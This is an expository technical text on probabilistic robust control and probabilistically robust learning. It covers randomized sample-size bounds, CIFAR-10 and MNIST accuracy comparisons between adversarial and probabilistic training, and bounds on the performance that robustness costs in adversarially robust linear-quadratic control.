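Worst-case design with structured uncertainty still guards against errors that hardly ever occur. Probabilistic robust control avoids this conservatism by giving the errors a probability distribution. The engineer draws random values of the error Δ, tests the control loop for each, and accepts a small chance of failure. Roberto Tempo, Giuseppe Calafiore and Fabrizio Dabbene describe the method in *Randomized Algorithms for Analysis and Control of Uncertain Systems, with Applications* (Springer, 2005 and 2013).

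If at least 1% of the possible plants are unstable, the chance that $N$ independent samples all turn out stable is at most $0.99^N$, which is below 0.1% for $N = 688$. An engineer who sees 688 stable samples can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of plants are unstable. The required number of samples does not depend on the number of uncertain parameters, whereas computing μ exactly becomes impractical as parameters are added.

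Designing a controller takes more samples than checking one, because a designer who tries many candidates on the same samples may find a bad one that passes by luck. With 1,000 fixed candidates, the chance that any candidate with a failure probability of at least 1% passes all $N$ samples is at most $1{,}000 \times 0.99^N$, and keeping this below 0.1% takes 1,375 samples. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) covers these sample sizes and algorithms that test candidates in sequence.

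Some control theorists judge a design by its chance of failure rather than its worst case, as in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control: Making the Case for Probabilistic Robust Control* (2007). The weakness of this approach is that the result depends on the chosen distribution. For the loop with twenty small errors, μ is 2 in every row below, but the chance of instability varies greatly.

| Assumption about the twenty errors | Chance of instability |
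|---|---|
| Independent, any value within the limits equally likely | 0.003% |
| Independent, each at its limit with a random sign | 2% |
| All identical, any value within the limits equally likely | 25% |

An engineer can measure valves from the factory to see which row applies. No one can do that for the choices of an attacker.

### Classifiers that withstand most perturbations

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to adversarial training. It places a probability distribution, usually the uniform one, over the ball around each image. The classifier fails on an image only if it misclassifies more than a share ρ of the perturbed versions. For a general loss function, the method replaces the largest loss in the ball with the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the ball. Setting ρ to zero gives essentially the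 worst case, and raising it lets the classifier ignore more of the ball.

In high dimensions, even a small ρ makes a large difference. For the linear classifier with 100 alternating weights, the worst perturbation in the $L_\infty$ ball lowers the margin by $100\varepsilon$. If each pixel moves at random instead, most of the changes cancel, and 99% of perturbations lower the margin by less than about $13\varepsilon$. The worst-case loss of margin grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the typical loss grows only with the square root of that number.

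Robey and colleagues proved a version of this for two classes with normally distributed features and an $L_2$ ball. For any fixed ρ above zero, the gap between the best probabilistically robust linear classifier and the best ordinary one shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows, but at ρ = 0 the gap remains. They also constructed problems in which full robustness takes many more training examples than probabilistic robustness.

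Their training method needs no search for the worst perturbation. It draws random perturbations of each image and minimises the average loss over the worst share ρ of them, which is never smaller than the threshold they want to lower. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255, they reported these accuracies:

| Training | Clean images | Images that withstand at least 99% of random perturbations | Images under gradient attack |
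|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

Probabilistic training nearly eliminated the loss of clean accuracy and gave the best result against random perturbations, but it was no better than ordinary training against an attacker. Its accuracy under attack on MNIST was 26.03%, compared with 94.45% for adversarial training.

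Much of the probabilistically trained network's lead against random perturbations comes from its higher clean accuracy. Of the images it classified correctly, the adversarially trained network still classified about 98% correctly under random perturbations, compared with about 94% for the probabilistic one (the third column divided by the second). Adversarial training already protected well against random noise, but it lowered clean accuracy.

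Robey and colleagues justify ignoring a small part of the ball by pointing to control theory and other fields, where a few rare events can cause much of the performance loss from worst-case design. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the comparison and calls adversarial training overly conservative, like robust control. The comparison holds for a camera with random sensor noise, which lands in a harmful 1% of the ball one time in a hundred. But an attacker with access to the network's gradients can search for that 1% directly, and even one who guesses at random has a 63% chance of hitting it within 100 attempts. Robey and colleagues found that lowering ρ raised accuracy under attack but reduced clean accuracy.

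The probability that an image is attacked is easier to defend than a probability distribution over the perturbations an attacker might pick. If half the attacked images have radius 4 and half have radius 8, model A makes fewer mistakes than B or C when attackers alter fewer than about 8% of all images. Model C makes the fewest when they alter more than about 77%, and B does in between. A developer can estimate this share from past traffic, though attackers may send more altered images once they learn that the developer has chosen A.

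### The price of an adversary in a linear system

For deep networks, developers find out what robustness costs by training a network and testing it. In some linear control problems, theorists can bound the cost in advance. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, borrowed the form of adversarial training and added both random noise $w_t$ and an adversary's disturbance $\delta_t$ to a plant:

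$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t + \delta_t.$$

The adversary knows the state and the noise so far, but not the future noise. The controller minimises the long-run average of

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \sum_t \big(x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t - \gamma^2\|\delta_t\|^2\big)\Big],$$

where $\gamma^2$ is the price the adversary pays per unit of squared disturbance, so a larger γ means a weaker adversary. As in adversarial training, a maximum sits inside an average. Here, however, the worst disturbance has a formula. It is a fixed matrix times the state that the noise and the controller would otherwise have produced, and standard equations give both that matrix and the best controller.

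Lee and colleagues then asked how much more the robust controller costs than the ordinary optimal one when there is no adversary. They bounded the extra cost from both sides:

$$c_1\,\frac{\sigma_w^2\,\eta^2}{\gamma^4} \;\le\; \text{extra cost} \;\le\; c_2\,\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\gamma^4\,\nu}.$$

Here $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are factors that do not affect the comparison. ν measures how strongly the commands can move the state in the direction that is hardest to control, and η measures how far disturbances can push the state under the ordinary controller. Robustness therefore sacrifices little performance when the plant is easy to steer in every direction, but a lot when disturbances build up.

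Comparing a strong actuator with one a tenth as strong shows the size of the effect in a single-state plant where $A$, $Q$, $R$ and the noise variance are all 1 and γ is 12.

| Actuator strength $B$ | Cost of the ordinary controller | Cost of the robust controller, no adversary | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 10.51 | 12.76 | 21% |

With the strong actuator, the ordinary controller already removes most of any disturbance within one step, so a robust design has almost nothing to change. With the weak actuator, disturbances linger, and the robust controller uses much larger commands to suppress them. These commands take extra effort even when the adversary is absent. Weakening the adversary quickly reduces the extra cost. For the weak actuator, raising γ from 20 to 40 cuts it from 0.126 to 0.006.

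*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the same group's analysis to estimating a state from noisy measurements. In that setting, the ordinary performance lost to robustness depends on how well the measurements reveal the state. In simulations of plants that were both hard to steer and hard to measure, the two weaknesses compounded and the loss was larger.
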